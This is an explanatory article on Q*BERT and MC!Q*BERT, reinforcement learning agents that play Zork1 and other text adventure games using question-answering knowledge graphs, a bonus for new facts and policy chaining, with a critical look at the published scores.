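# Q*BERT and MC!Q*BERT: exploration strategies for text adventure games

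## Text adventure games and the dark cellar in Zork

Q\*BERT and MC!Q\*BERT are computer programs, or agents, that learn to play text adventure games by trial and error. *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues, 2020) introduced both. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, Ethan Tien and Mark Riedl worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Matthew Hausknecht worked at Microsoft Research. They posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 12 June 2020, and it seems to have stayed a preprint. Ammanabrolu's research group, PEARLS Lab, gives a conference or journal for most of his papers in its *Publications* list, but only arXiv for this one.

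A text adventure game, also called interactive fiction, is played entirely through text. The program describes a place, the player types a command in something close to English, and the program prints what happens next. Zork, one of the earliest, came out in 1977 for the PDP-10 mainframe. Its developers later founded Infocom and split the game into three commercial titles. Researchers mostly use the first, which they call Zork1.

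Zork1 opens in a field beside a white house with a boarded front door and a small mailbox. If the player types *open mailbox*, the reply is "Opening the small mailbox reveals a leaflet." Typing *read leaflet* displays a welcome message describing "a game of adventure, danger, and low cunning". The player explores, picks up objects, solves puzzles and scores up to 350 points. The aim is to bring 19 treasures to a trophy case. Singh, Singh and Modi (2021) point out in *Pre-trained Language Models as Prior Knowledge for Playing Text-based Games* that a learning agent does not know this aim when it starts. It has only the points to guide it.

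### Learning from the score

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this situation. At each step the agent reads an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, which in these games is the change in score. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, is a neural network here. Training adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The goal is to maximize the expected total reward over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less than immediate ones. The agent plays the same game thousands of times. Each play-through is an episode, and in the early experiments an episode ended at death, at victory or after 100 commands that had some effect. A complete walkthrough of Zork1 takes about 400 steps, so nobody expected these agents to finish it.

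The agent sees text about the current room, never the full state of the game, which includes the position of every object and character, what the player carries, and which doors are open. A player standing in the cellar reads nothing about the lantern left upstairs. Researchers therefore model the games as partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard formalism with seven parts: the states, the probabilities of moving between them, the words available for commands, the observations, the probability of each observation in each state, the reward function, and the discount factor γ. In practice, the software issues the commands *look* and *inventory* for the agent at every step and then restores the saved game, so the agent gets a current description of the room and its possessions without using a turn.

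### How many commands there are

Zork1's parser, which interprets typed commands, recognises 697 words, and solving the game takes commands of up to five words. This gives 697⁵, or about 1.64 × 10¹⁴, possible five-word commands at every step, nearly all of them gibberish.

In *Interactive Fiction Games*, Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) reduced the number of possible commands with templates. They built Jericho, an open-source framework that lets learning agents play human-written text adventures. Jericho can extract the command patterns that a game's parser accepts, such as "put __ in __". The agent first picks a pattern and then fills the blanks with words from the game's vocabulary. Zork1 has 237 templates with at most two blanks each and a vocabulary of 697 words, which makes 237 × 697², or about 115 million commands. This is about 1.4 million times fewer than without templates,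 but still a large number. Several earlier agents had avoided this problem by working with at most a few hundred commands, in some cases taken from a walkthrough of the game.

Most template commands do nothing either. Commands that would change the state of the game at that moment are called valid actions. Jericho finds them by brute force. It saves the game and tries each template with each combination of the objects in view. After each try, it checks whether the game's internal tree of objects and locations has changed, then restores the save. A few changes don't affect that tree, so the method occasionally misses a valid action. The resulting lists are short, with 4 to 19 entries in a Zork1 play-through that Hausknecht and colleagues printed.

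Such a list gives the agent a lot of help, and Hausknecht and colleagues ask researchers to declare it as a "handicap". The Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network, or DRRN, needs the list at every step because it chooses its commands from it. KG-A2C, the knowledge-graph agent on which Q\*BERT builds, composes its own commands from templates and uses the list during training to learn which templates and words are worth trying. *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) reports that KG-A2C scored no points in Zork1 when it was trained without the list.

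### The cellar

The player enters the white house through a window at the back. A rug in the living room hides a trap door to the cellar. The table follows the DRRN play-through that Hausknecht and colleagues printed, from the window onward, and shows the number of valid actions at each step.

| Command | Valid actions on offer | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| open window | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| west (into the kitchen) | 6 | +10 | 10 |
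| west (into the living room) | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| push rug | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| open cover (of the trap door) | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| take all (the lantern and a sword) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| down (into the cellar) | 9 | +25 | 35 |
| turn on lantern | 19 | 0 | 35 |
| south | 7 | 0 | 35 |
| east (into an art gallery) | 8 | 0 | 35 |
| take paintings | 8 | +4 | 39 |

When the player enters the dark cellar, the trap door crashes shut and someone bars it from above, so the player can't go back for anything left behind. The game warns, "You are likely to be eaten by a grue." The grue is a monster that kills players who explore without a light, and dying loses the player points. The player can avoid this by taking the brass lantern (many papers call it the lamp) from the living room and switching it on. Neither action earns points, but entering the cellar earns 25, with or without the lantern.

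Another early reward is a jewelled egg, worth 5 points, in a bird's nest up a tree outside the house. The egg, kitchen and cellar are worth 40 points together. An agent that skips the egg has 35 points when it reaches the cellar, and learning agents stopped there. DRRN averaged 32.6 points over its last hundred episodes, and KG-A2C averaged 34. Ammanabrolu and colleagues report a maximum of 35 for both KG-A2C and Q\*BERT, meaning the best score an agent reached consistently across runs.

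In January 2020 Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht attributed the plateau to a troll, the first enemy the player can beat, and said their agent had learned to collect only the points available without a fight. By June the explanation had changed to the grue. A score in the mid-thirties fits either explanation, because both obstacles come soon after the same 25 points. People seem to have more trouble with the troll. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht asked ten players who knew the genre but not Zork1 to try it without a walkthrough. Five reached about 40 points and died fighting the troll, mostly because they had not brought a weapon. Three died in hidden traps with 5 to 15 points, and the other two reached around 70. A person holding a lantern knows to light it when a room is pitch black, but an agent that starts with no knowledge of lanterns has to discover this by accident.

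Earlier agents did sometimes light the lantern and get out of the cellar. In the run in the table, DRRN lights it and leaves the cellar with its next reward. Its network had learned something about the danger, since in the dark it put the expected future reward at 7.35 for turning on the lantern and at −6.69 for walking north. In a transcript that Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht published, KG-A2C also lights the lantern in the cellar, then takes the painting for a total of 44. The claim in the June paper's abstract that a learning agent gets past the grue "for the first time" is therefore too strong. The paper later makes the weaker claim that most earlier agents "failed to consistently clear" such obstacles. GamesBeat's news report from the same month, *Researchers combine reinforcement learning and NLP to escape a Grue monster*, also uses "consistently". The averages support the weaker claim,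 since an agent that regularly went on from the cellar to the painting should average close to 39 or better.

### Bottlenecks

The cellar is the leading example of what Ammanabrolu and colleagues call a bottleneck, and they define the term formally. They begin with a dependency graph of the game. Each vertex describes a state s by three things: the places the player must have visited to get there, the items the player must have, and the reward r(s). An arrow runs from one vertex to another when the first state meets the requirements of the second. The arrows never form a loop, so it is possible to sort the vertices into levels l₁, l₂, …, lₙ, with everything a state depends on at an earlier level and no two states on the same level depending on each other. The set of bottlenecks is then

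The states of a text adventure game can be sorted into levels l₁, l₂, and so on, so that each state comes after the states it depends on. A state is a bottleneck if it is the only one in its level and some state s in a later level has a nonzero reward r(s). The set of bottlenecks is therefore B = { b : b ∈ lᵢ and |lᵢ| = 1, and some s ∈ lⱼ with j > i has r(s) ≠ 0 }. The dark cellar in Zork is an example, because the player needs a lit lamp to get through it safely and reach the rewards beyond.

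A bottleneck is the only vertex on its level, and at least one rewarded state comes after it. The player must pass through that state to score more points, whatever route they have taken.

The paper's first example of a bottleneck is the location Behind House. Many paths through the forest lead there, and many things become possible once the player is indoors, but the kitchen window opens only from that location. The kitchen is worth 10 points. In the cellar, the bottleneck depends on an item, because the player needs a lit lantern to reach the painting and the other underground rewards. Later bottlenecks can instead depend on visiting a place. One room is under water until the player has visited the reservoir controls and drained it, and the game does not reward that step either.

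Taken literally, the definition of a bottleneck is stricter than the idea behind it. The egg in the tree and the window do not depend on each other. If they fall on the same level of the graph, Behind House is no longer alone there and stops being a bottleneck, although the game has not changed. Ammanabrolu and colleagues avoid this in their drawing of the graph by grouping areas with many free choices into clouds. The problem does little harm in practice, because no agent receives the graph. The definition describes the kind of place where agents get stuck, but an agent has to recognise such a place by other signs.

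The bottleneck formula also covers places where agents don't get stuck. They pass Behind House easily, for example, because two commands (*open window*, *west*) earn 10 points immediately. For the cellar, agents must meet the requirement earlier, in another room, and they earn no points for doing so.

### Why random exploration fails

An agent can only learn from rewards it has reached, and at first it reaches them by chance. Agents before MC!Q\*BERT explored in simple ways. Some used ε-greedy, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action the agent currently rates highest. Others, including KG-A2C, sample each action from their policy's probability distribution.

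The figures in the table give a rough idea of the odds for an agent that picks at random from the valid actions. From the living room, the shortest way to the 25 points is to push the rug, open the trap door and go down without the lantern. That takes three right choices, from lists of 9, 9 and 10 actions, or one chance in 810. From the dark cellar, with the lantern already in hand, the shortest way to the painting takes four right choices, from lists of 19, 7, 8 and 8, or about one chance in 8,500, and the painting is worth 4 points. Longer routes also exist, so the true odds are better than this, though a wrong turn in the dark can be fatal. The odds are far worse for an agent that has to compose its own commands from templates.

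Training makes the problem harder still. Going down the stairs earns 25 points with or without the lantern, so training reinforces whichever sequence gets there soonest. Picking up the lantern delays that reward by one command. With discounting, the delay makes taking the lantern slightly worse than leaving it, until the agent has also found the painting often enough to connect it with the lantern. In a short version of the work from February 2020, Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues (2020) likewise explain that the right sequence is reinforced only when the agent reaches the next reward beyond the bottleneck, which happens too rarely. Meanwhile, the policy increasingly favors the quick way down, and the agent tries the alternatives less and less. KG-A2C's training already included a term meant to keep the agent from settling on one route too early, but its score still levelled off at 34.

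## Q*BERT: building a knowledge graph by answering questions

Q\*BERT is largely KG-A2C, but it builds its knowledge graph differently. In both agents, the graph is a set of facts of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (you, have, sword). The game describes only the current room, so the graph serves as a map and a record of what the agent has seen elsewhere.

KG-A2C fills its graph with OpenIE, a general-purpose program from Stanford that extracts such triples from English sentences. For example, the description of Zork1's living room yields a wooden door that "appears to be" "nailed shut". OpenIE works poorly on the semi-structured text of these games, so Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht added their own rules. A tagger picks out nouns and adjectives, and the agent checks whether the game accepts the command *examine* for each. Accepted words go into the graph as things the player can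 interact with. At the start of Zork1, these words are *boarded*, *small*, *front*, *door*, *white*, *mailbox*, *house* and *all*.

Q\*BERT drops OpenIE and the tagger. A language model answers questions about the text instead, and its answers become the facts.

### From the text to the graph

At each step the agent receives four pieces of text: the room description, the game's reply to the last command, the inventory, and the last command itself. They go straight into the policy network, where gated recurrent units (networks that read a text piece by piece) condense them into a vector. They also go to the language model, along with a fixed set of questions:

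- "What is my current location?"
- "What objects are around me?"
- "What am I carrying?"
- "What attributes does x object have?", once for each object

The language model is ALBERT, a lighter variant of BERT. It answers by selecting part of the text it is given, so it can't give an answer that the text doesn't contain. The code repository *Q\*BERT* (Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues, 2020) uses the large version of ALBERT and sets a confidence threshold for its answers.

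Q\*BERT still uses hand-written rules to turn the answers into facts. One rule links a room to the objects in it, as in (kitchen, has, lamp). Another links objects to their attributes, as in (egg, is, treasure), and a third links the player to the inventory. The last rule doesn't need an answer from ALBERT: when the agent moves, it links the old room to the new one by the direction of travel.

The policy network needs numbers, so a relational graph convolutional network, or R-GCN, converts the graph into a vector. Each thing i in the graph has its own vector hᵢ, which the network updates from the things linked to it:

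hᵢ′ = σ( W₀hᵢ + Σᵣ Σⱼ (1/cᵢ,ᵣ) Wᵣhⱼ )

The inner sum runs over every thing j that relation r links to i, and the outer sum runs over the relations. The network learns the weight matrices W₀ and Wᵣ, cᵢ,ᵣ is a normalising constant, and σ is a nonlinear function. Each relation has its own matrix, so "the window is open" and "the window is in the kitchen" can change the window's vector in different ways. A final layer produces one vector for the whole graph.

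KG-A2C used a graph attention network here, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It also fed the current score to the policy, which Q\*BERT does not do. Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021) write in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* that Q\*BERT's policy does not use relationship information. This contradicts the formula, although Riedl and Ammanabrolu also worked on Q\*BERT. If they are right about the agent as it ran, its policy received information about which things were connected but not how they were connected.

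### From the graph to a command

Q\*BERT takes its method of choosing commands from KG-A2C. One network, the template decoder, picks a command pattern τ, and an object decoder then fills the blanks one after another, taking the earlier choices into account. The probability of a command in state s is therefore

π(τ | s) × π(o₁ | s, τ) × π(o₂ | s, τ, o₁)

for a pattern with two blanks. The graph mask limits the words o₁ and o₂ to those that appear both in the knowledge graph and in the game's vocabulary. Without it, a two-blank pattern in Zork1 has 697², or 485,809, possible fillings. KG-A2C's eight words at the start of the game leave 64. Q\*BERT's graph names only three things there (*door*, *mailbox* and *west*), which leaves 9.

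The mask is based on the assumption that players rarely need to name something they have not seen. Because this assumption sometimes fails, KG-A2C also allows random vocabulary words with a small probability. Q\*BERT presumably does the same, since Ammanabrolu and colleagues report no other changes to the training method.

That method is advantage actor-critic, or A2C. Besides choosing commands, the network estimates V(s), the total future reward it expects from state s. After a command earns reward r and leads to state s′, training computes the advantage, A = r + γV(s′) − V(s). If the advantage is positive, the result was better than expected, and training makes the chosen template and words more likely in that state. If it is negative, training makes them less likely. Two extra terms in the training objective raise the probability of templates in Jericho's list of valid actions and of words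 in the graph mask.

### From West of House to the Kitchen

Ammanabrolu and colleagues show Q\*BERT's graph for five steps at the start of Zork1. The table lists some of the facts that appear at each step.

| Location | New facts | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| West of House | (you, in, west), (mailbox, in, west), (door, is, animate) | go north |
| North of House | (north_of_house, north, west), (windows, in, north_of_house) | go east |
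| Behind House | (behind_house, east, north_of_house), (window, in, behind_house) | open window |
| Behind House | (windows, is, open) | enters the house |
| Kitchen | (you, in, kitchen), (behind_house, in, kitchen), (table, in, kitchen) | |

The graph tracks the agent's position correctly throughout and still includes the mailbox when the agent reaches the kitchen, but it also contains many mistakes. ALBERT shortens "West of House" to "west", which gives the first room the same name as a compass direction. The graph soon includes (west, in, west). The kitchen's description mentions a passage to the west, so the graph also gains (west, in, kitchen), as if the field outside were in the kitchen.

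When the agent opens the window behind the house, the graph wrongly marks the boarded-up windows on the north side as open, then loses that fact one step later. The graph also contains the fact (behind_house, in, kitchen), which seems to record the agent's move indoors but uses the same relation, "in", that places the table in the kitchen.

The oddest facts are the attributes, which list the door, the mailbox, the trees and the table as "animate". ALBERT probably learned this from its training data. In a Jericho-QA sample from the game Detective, the correct answer for a piece of paper is "legible, animate", and a later dataset from the same group lists a tunnel and a sign as animate in its ground truth.

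Many of these errors have little effect on the agent. The mask allows *open window* only if the word *window* is in the graph, but the graph's statement about the window doesn't have to be true. Missing objects are more serious. The kitchen's description mentions a brown sack and a glass bottle, but only the table is added to the graph, so the mask blocks commands about the sack and the bottle.

Because the graph is written in words, people can also inspect what the agent has stored. HEX-RL, an agent by Peng and colleagues, builds its graph the same way and explains its decisions by turning the facts that most influenced them into sentences such as "I have bottle". Peng and colleagues showed 40 people these explanations next to phrases picked from the game's text. The graph-based explanations did better on confidence in the agent's choice, human-likeness and understandability, though errors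 in the graph caused some bad explanations.

### Training ALBERT on Jericho-QA

Ammanabrolu and colleagues took an ALBERT model already trained on SQuAD, a general question-answering dataset, and trained it further on text adventure games. They ran two agents through the games that Jericho supports, one that plays perfectly and one that explores at random, and read the true locations, objects and attributes from the game engine. They turned these into a dataset of questions and answers called Jericho-QA, with 221,453 pairs for training and 56,667 for testing. The test pairs all come from the nine games in which they later evaluated Q\*BERT, and the training pairs come only from other games.

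The paper describes the engine as "off-limits" once Q\*BERT itself is in training, but its trace shows that ALBERT's input at every step includes a list of about a hundred possible attributes, from *edible* to *is_spell_book*, and such attributes come from the engine. ALBERT needs the list because it can only select words from its input, and a room description seldom says that a note is "legible". The list doesn't show which object has which attribute, and it is identical for Zork1 and Detective, so it probably pools labels from many games. The valid actions used in training also come from the engine, and they help much more, as KG-A2C's failure without them showed.

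ALBERT's answers exactly matched the answer key 8.03% of the time in Deephome and 63.89% in Pentari, the lowest and highest rates among the nine test games. The mean was about 44%. Some mismatches may come from errors in the answer key. The Detective sample includes two questions about the attributes of "paper" with different answers, the second being "room, animate".

### Testing the graph by itself

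Correct answers don't guarantee a correct graph, because rules still have to turn the answers into a graph. *Modeling Worlds in Text* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2021) tested the graphs directly. Its dataset, JerichoWorld, pairs game text with the true knowledge graph from the game engine. It has 24,198 training examples from 27 games and 7,836 test examples from the same nine games as before. The task is to predict the graph that results from a command, and a fact counts only if its subject, relation and object are all correct.

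Q\*BERT's method, with some further training on JerichoWorld, reached an exact-match score of 32.78%, compared with 4.70% for KG-A2C's OpenIE and rules. A third system, which generated the graph one token at a time, reached 14.29%. In Zork1, Q\*BERT's method scored 24.56% and KG-A2C's scored 3.72%. These scores are the clearest evidence that asking questions builds a better graph than OpenIE did, though the resulting graph is still far from the true one.

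Ammanabrolu and Riedl give two reasons for the remaining errors. The first is that ALBERT tends to select too much text. When asked for its location at the start of Zork1, it answers "open field west of a white house, with a boarded front door". Its score rose to 53.58% when they counted matching words instead of whole facts, which suggests that it often finds the right information but the rules fail to put it in the right form. The second reason is that ALBERT can't report things the text doesn't mention, such as a sword inside a locked chest.

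Their next system, the Worldformer, learns to predict how the graph will change, so it can guess at such hidden facts. *Learning Knowledge Graph-based World Models of Textual Environments* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2021) reports an overall score of 39.15% for the Worldformer and 32.79% for Q\*BERT's method. Nearly half of that gap comes from Deephome, where the Worldformer scored 41.87% and Q\*BERT's method scored 4.42%. Q\*BERT's method scored slightly higher in Zork1.

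### Scores in the games

The better graph did little to raise the final scores. The table shows scores averaged over the last hundred training episodes and five runs, alongside ALBERT's exact-match rate on Jericho-QA.

| Game | Points available | Exact match (%) | KG-A2C average | Q\*BERT average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 350 | 40.01 | 34 | 33.6 |
| Library | 30 | 36.76 | 14.3 | 10.0 |
| Detective | 360 | 60.28 | 207.9 | 246.1 |
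| Balances | 51 | 55.26 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Pentari | 70 | 63.89 | 50.7 | 48.2 |
| Ztuu | 100 | 28.71 | 6 | 5 |
| Ludicorp | 150 | 52.32 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Deephome | 300 | 8.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Temple | 35 | 48.92 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

Q\*BERT scored higher than KG-A2C in Detective and, barely, in Temple. It tied in Deephome and scored lower in the other six games, mostly by small margins. The gap in Ztuu may be larger than it looks, since Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht originally reported a score of 9.2 for KG-A2C there.

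Peng and colleagues list higher average scores for Q\*BERT, including 35 in Zork1 and 274 in Detective, but these two figures match its maximum scores from 2020. Their table lists Q\*BERT's 2020 averages under another agent, SHA-KG, for all nine games, so some columns are probably misaligned.

Q\*BERT reached its final level of performance in Zork1 in fewer steps than KG-A2C, and Ammanabrolu and colleagues say the other games show the same trend. They credit the question-answering model for this speed. That is plausible, but Q\*BERT also has a different graph encoder, and they did not test the two changes separately. The comparison also leaves out ALBERT's earlier training on other text adventure games.

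### Do better answers bring better scores?

Ammanabrolu and colleagues see "a direct correlation" between the quality of the graph and Q\*BERT's performance. They point to Detective, where ALBERT answered questions well and Q\*BERT beat KG-A2C, and to Ztuu, where both ALBERT and Q\*BERT did poorly. Pentari is an exception, because ALBERT did best there but Q\*BERT still fell short of KG-A2C.

The nine games together give the claim little support. The Spearman correlation between exact match and Q\*BERT's score relative to KG-A2C's is 0.2, where 1 means the two measures rank the games identically and 0 means no relation. Without Deephome, where both agents score only one point, the correlation rises to 0.45, which is still weak evidence from eight games.

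Exact match has a correlation of 0.78 with the share of the available points that Q\*BERT collects. It has the same correlation with KG-A2C's scores, even though KG-A2C doesn't use ALBERT. The correlation is therefore more likely to arise because some games are easier both to read and to play than because better answers help Q\*BERT score.

Deephome suggests one way a bad graph can hurt an agent. Both Q\*BERT's method and KG-A2C's rules did worse on it than on any other game in JerichoWorld, and KG-A2C's rules scored only 0.49%. When Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht removed the graph mask from KG-A2C, its average score in Deephome rose from 1 to 29.2. The graph contained so little that the mask may have been blocking words the agent needed. Across 28 games, the mask helped in ten and hurt in six.

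In Zork1 the graph had little effect on the final score even in KG-A2C. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht found that a version with no graph at all also reached about 34 points, and that versions with access to one got there only slightly sooner. (Their appendix gives a lower figure, 27, for the version without the mask.)

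## MC!Q*BERT: noticing a dead end and going back

Q\*BERT builds a better graph than KG-A2C but still stops at the cellar. MC!Q\*BERT, short for Modularly Chained Q\*BERT, keeps Q\*BERT's network and graph but changes how the agent explores. The agent earns a reward for learning new facts, and when progress stops, it restarts training from earlier points on its best route.

### A reward for new facts

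The simplest sign that an agent is stuck is that its score has stopped rising. Ammanabrolu and colleagues considered this too unreliable by itself, because points are rare in these games and an agent can go a long time without scoring while still finding new rooms. They therefore added intrinsic motivation, an internal reward for adding facts to the agent's knowledge graph. An agent that is really stuck finds nothing new, so its graph stops growing too.

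In slightly simplified notation, the bonus at step t is

bₜ = Δ(KG_global − KGₜ), where KG_global = KG₁ ∪ KG₂ ∪ … ∪ KGₜ₋₁

KGₜ is the current graph, KG_global is the set of all facts the agent has ever had in its graph, and the minus sign means set difference. The total reward combines the bonus with the game's own reward gₜ:

rₜ = gₜ + α bₜ (gₜ + ε) / r_max

Here α sets the weight of the bonus, ε is a small constant, and r_max is the highest possible score, which is 350 in Zork1. The scaling is meant to keep the bonus from outweighing the points.

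Suppose α is 1, ε is 0.01 and the agent's first visit to the kitchen adds five facts to KG_global, such as (you, in, kitchen) and (table, in, kitchen). The visit also earns 10 points, so the agent receives 10 + 5 × 10.01/350, or about 10.14. When it enters the kitchen in the next episode, it gets the 10 points again but no bonus, because all five facts are already in KG_global. If repeated facts counted, the agent could keep collecting the bonus by walking in and out of the kitchen.

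The example follows the paper's written explanation, which differs from its printed formula. The formula uses KG_global − KGₜ, which contains the facts the agent used to have and no longer has, such as (you, in, west) from the start of the game. Taken literally, it would reward the agent for losing facts. The new facts are KGₜ − KG_global. Peng and colleagues reprinted the formula in the same order, and *Story Shaping* (2023), a paper on training agents to imitate behaviour from stories, also uses that order.

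In the code's README, Ammanabrolu and colleagues describe the bonus as the "size set of all edges seen before", which doesn't clear this up. The code matches the text if it uses the growth of that set, but if it uses the size itself, the agent earns a bonus at every step, even when it learns nothing.

The scaling is also unclear. Ammanabrolu and colleagues define gₜ as the game reward, which would be the change in score at that step, but they also write that they scale the bonus by the "game score", which suggests the running total. Both are 10 on the first visit to the kitchen, but they differ when the agent picks up the lantern, which earns no points. If picking it up adds one fact and the agent has 10 points, the bonus is about 0.03 when scaled by the running total and about 0.00003 when scaled by the change in score. The README calls the term *base_score*, which fits the running total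 better, but it also uses that name for the game reward itself. Its formula for the combined reward has no α, so the weight there is effectively 1.

### Going back from the cellar

MC!Q\*BERT trains like Q\*BERT until it stops improving. As it trains, it stores each state it passes through with the knowledge graph at that point, and it keeps a separate copy of the policy and states that gave the best result so far. If it goes longer than a set limit, called patience, without improving on that result in points or new facts, it treats this as a bottleneck.

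In the cellar, the algorithm would work like this:

1. The agent has learned to go through the kitchen and down the trap door without the lantern, for 35 points. It finds nothing more in the dark, and its patience runs out.
2. It returns to the last state on its best route and trains a new policy from scratch for N steps. That state is the dark cellar, so the new policy has little chance of doing better.
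3. It goes back one state further and again trains a new policy from scratch. Now it is in the living room with the trap door open, and the lantern is within reach.
4. One of these policies takes the lantern, goes down, lights it and gets the painting. This makes 39 points, so the agent adds the policy to its chain and continues training.
5. If no stored state leads to a better result, training ends.

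This produces a series of frozen policies that play one after another. The first takes the agent as far as the living room, and the second continues from there. Ammanabrolu and colleagues relate this to options, an older reinforcement learning idea in which an agent splits a task into sub-tasks and uses a separate policy for each.

Restarting from the open trap door makes the search much shorter. Reaching the painting with a lit lantern takes six correct commands from there, instead of about 13 from the start of the game. The new policy may also learn to go straight downstairs for the 25 points, but that only equals the old score, so the agent doesn't keep the policy.

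Stalled progress is a looser test than the formal definition of a bottleneck, because an agent can also stall when it only needs more time to explore.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues set patience to 3,000 and stored 40 states. The agent plays 16 copies of the game in parallel, and three quarters of them must stall before it returns to an earlier state. Patience is measured in steps in the algorithm but in episodes in the appendix, and each episode can last a hundred steps or more. Their list of settings does not include a value for N.

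Forty states are enough to cover a direct route from the mailbox to the cellar. They may not be enough later in the game, because the player may have left a necessary item far behind.

### Maximum scores in nine games

Ammanabrolu and colleagues compared policy chaining with Go-Explore, an exploration algorithm by Ecoffet and colleagues. Go-Explore keeps an archive of promising situations, called cells, and repeatedly picks one at random to explore from, with a preference for high scores. In GO!Q\*BERT, Ammanabrolu and colleagues' version, a cell combines the game state with a snapshot of the knowledge graph, and Q\*BERT plays 32 steps from each chosen cell while it continues to train. GO!Q\*BERT also receives the bonus for new facts, but it doesn't test whether it is stuck.

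Each agent had five runs on each of the nine games, with up to a million steps for each of the 16 parallel copies. The table shows maximum scores averaged over the five runs.

| Game | KG-A2C | Q\*BERT | MC!Q\*BERT without bonus | MC!Q\*BERT | GO!Q\*BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 35 | 35 | 32 | 41.6 | 31 |
| Library | 19 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 18 |
| Detective | 214 | 274 | 320 | 330 | 304 |
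| Balances | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pentari | 56 | 56 | 56 | 58 | 40 |
| Ztuu | 9 | 5 | 5 | 11.8 | 5 |
| Ludicorp | 19 | 19 | 19 | 22.8 | 20.6 |
| Deephome | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Temple | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The full MC!Q\*BERT has the highest score in five games and ties for the highest in three. In Deephome it scores 6, while the version without the bonus scores 8. The abstract's claim that the method outperforms the state of the art "on nine text games" is therefore too strong, though elsewhere the paper gives the figure as eight out of nine, which includes the ties.

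Most of the gains are small in points. The exception is Detective, where the maximum score rises from 214 with KG-A2C to 274 with Q\*BERT and 320 with policy chaining, though the bonus adds only the last 10 points. The bonus matters more in Zork1, Ztuu and Ludicorp, where chaining without it does no better than plain Q\*BERT.

In Zork1, the average of 41.6 lies between 40, the total without the painting, and 44, the total with it. Two runs at 44 and three at 40 would give this average, which would mean most runs missed the painting. Ammanabrolu and colleagues don't list the runs separately, so other combinations are possible, but the average alone doesn't show that the agent gets past the cellar every time.

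### Does the bonus explain the difference?

According to Ammanabrolu and colleagues, MC!Q\*BERT without the bonus finds the 10 points in the kitchen and then the 25 in the cellar, forgets how to get the egg, and never gets past the grue. They say the bonus prevents this by making the agent less greedy, so that it learns to collect both the egg and the cellar's points, and by rewarding useful steps that earn no points, such as picking up the lantern.

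The second reason is hard to reconcile with the formula. Peng and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.9 for HEX-RL, which they trained by the same A2C method. With that value, if an agent at the open trap door takes the lantern first, it values the 25 points at 22.5, a loss of 2.5. If the weight is 1 and the code counts only new facts, the bonus for one new fact is at most about 0.03, so even ten would bring only 0.3. The agent also gets this bonus only once, unless it uses the code's option to clear its record of known facts when it restarts.

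The painting doesn't fully make up for the delay either. Its 4 points come five commands after the agent takes the lantern, so their discounted value at that moment is about 2.4. Avoiding the penalty for dying in the dark may make up the rest. Backtracking avoids this problem because it compares the scores of whole policies, so a policy that earns 39 points ranks above one that earns 35, however long each takes.

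The bonus may therefore help more by changing when the agent goes back than by rewarding it for the lantern. If new facts count as progress, an agent that is still exploring has more time before its patience runs out. Without the bonus, the agent may go back too early, fail to improve from any of the stored states and end its training. This could explain why chaining without the bonus scored 32 in Zork1, 3 points less than Q\*BERT without chaining. Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that the bonus made bottleneck detection more accurate in Zork1, but they didn't test its two roles separately.

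They also didn't test Q\*BERT with the bonus but without chaining. Peng and colleagues partly filled this gap by training HEX-RL with and without the same bonus. Its maximum score in Zork1 was 40 either way, and its average barely changed, from 29.8 to 30.2. The bonus raised the maximum in Pentari from 55 to 60, in Ztuu from 5 to 9 and in Library from 19 to 21. The comparison is rough because HEX-RL has a different network and trained for only 100,000 steps, but it suggests that the bonus alone isn't enough to get an agent to the painting.

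ALBERT's answers were least accurate in Deephome, where the bonus seems to have hurt performance. Many of the "new facts" there were probably mistakes, which would make the bonus a poor guide to progress. Ammanabrolu and colleagues don't explain this result.

### The February version

An earlier experiment makes it harder to attribute MC!Q*BERT's results to its bonus for new facts. In February 2020, Ammanabrolu and colleagues added policy chaining and Go-Explore to KG-A2C and tested both in Zork1. The agent with chaining had no such bonus and went back when its score had not risen for 35 steps.

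| Agent in February 2020 | Score in Zork1 |
|---|---|
| A2C (no knowledge graph) | 32 |
| KG-A2C | 34 |
| A2C with chaining | 11.8 |
| KG-A2C with chaining | 41.8 |
| A2C with Go-Explore | 40 |
| KG-A2C with Go-Explore | 44 |

Without the bonus, chaining reached 41.8 in February but only 32 in June. With the bonus, the June agent reached 41.6, about the same as the February score. The June paper calls the bonus "crucial for bottleneck detection". That may be true of Q\*BERT with the June settings, but it was not true of KG-A2C in February. The June paper doesn't cite the earlier results.

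Go-Explore's score changed even more, falling from 44 in February to 31 in June. Ammanabrolu and colleagues suggest that GO!Q\*BERT settled on a high-scoring route too early because it could not "backtrack and rethink" that route. But Go-Explore can return to any cell in its archive, including one in the living room, although it is less likely to choose earlier cells because it favors high scores. The February agent used nearly the same procedure, with 30 steps per cell instead of 32, and had the best score in that experiment. The drop may be due to the switch from KG-A2C to Q\*BERT or to some other change between the versions.

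The February scores differ between two printings of the paper. In the workshop printing, Ammanabrolu and colleagues give 40.8 for KG-A2C with chaining and 40 for KG-A2C with Go-Explore, again averaged over five runs. The text still describes both agents as passing the bottleneck at 40 points. Since the scores vary this much between printings, a gap of one or two points between agents means little.

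According to both printings, chaining needs the knowledge graph. A2C with chaining but no graph scored 11.8, far below plain A2C. Ammanabrolu and colleagues think the graph makes it more efficient to detect bottlenecks and to explore after going back. They also found that KG-A2C learned faster with chaining than with Go-Explore, an advantage even if the final scores are close.

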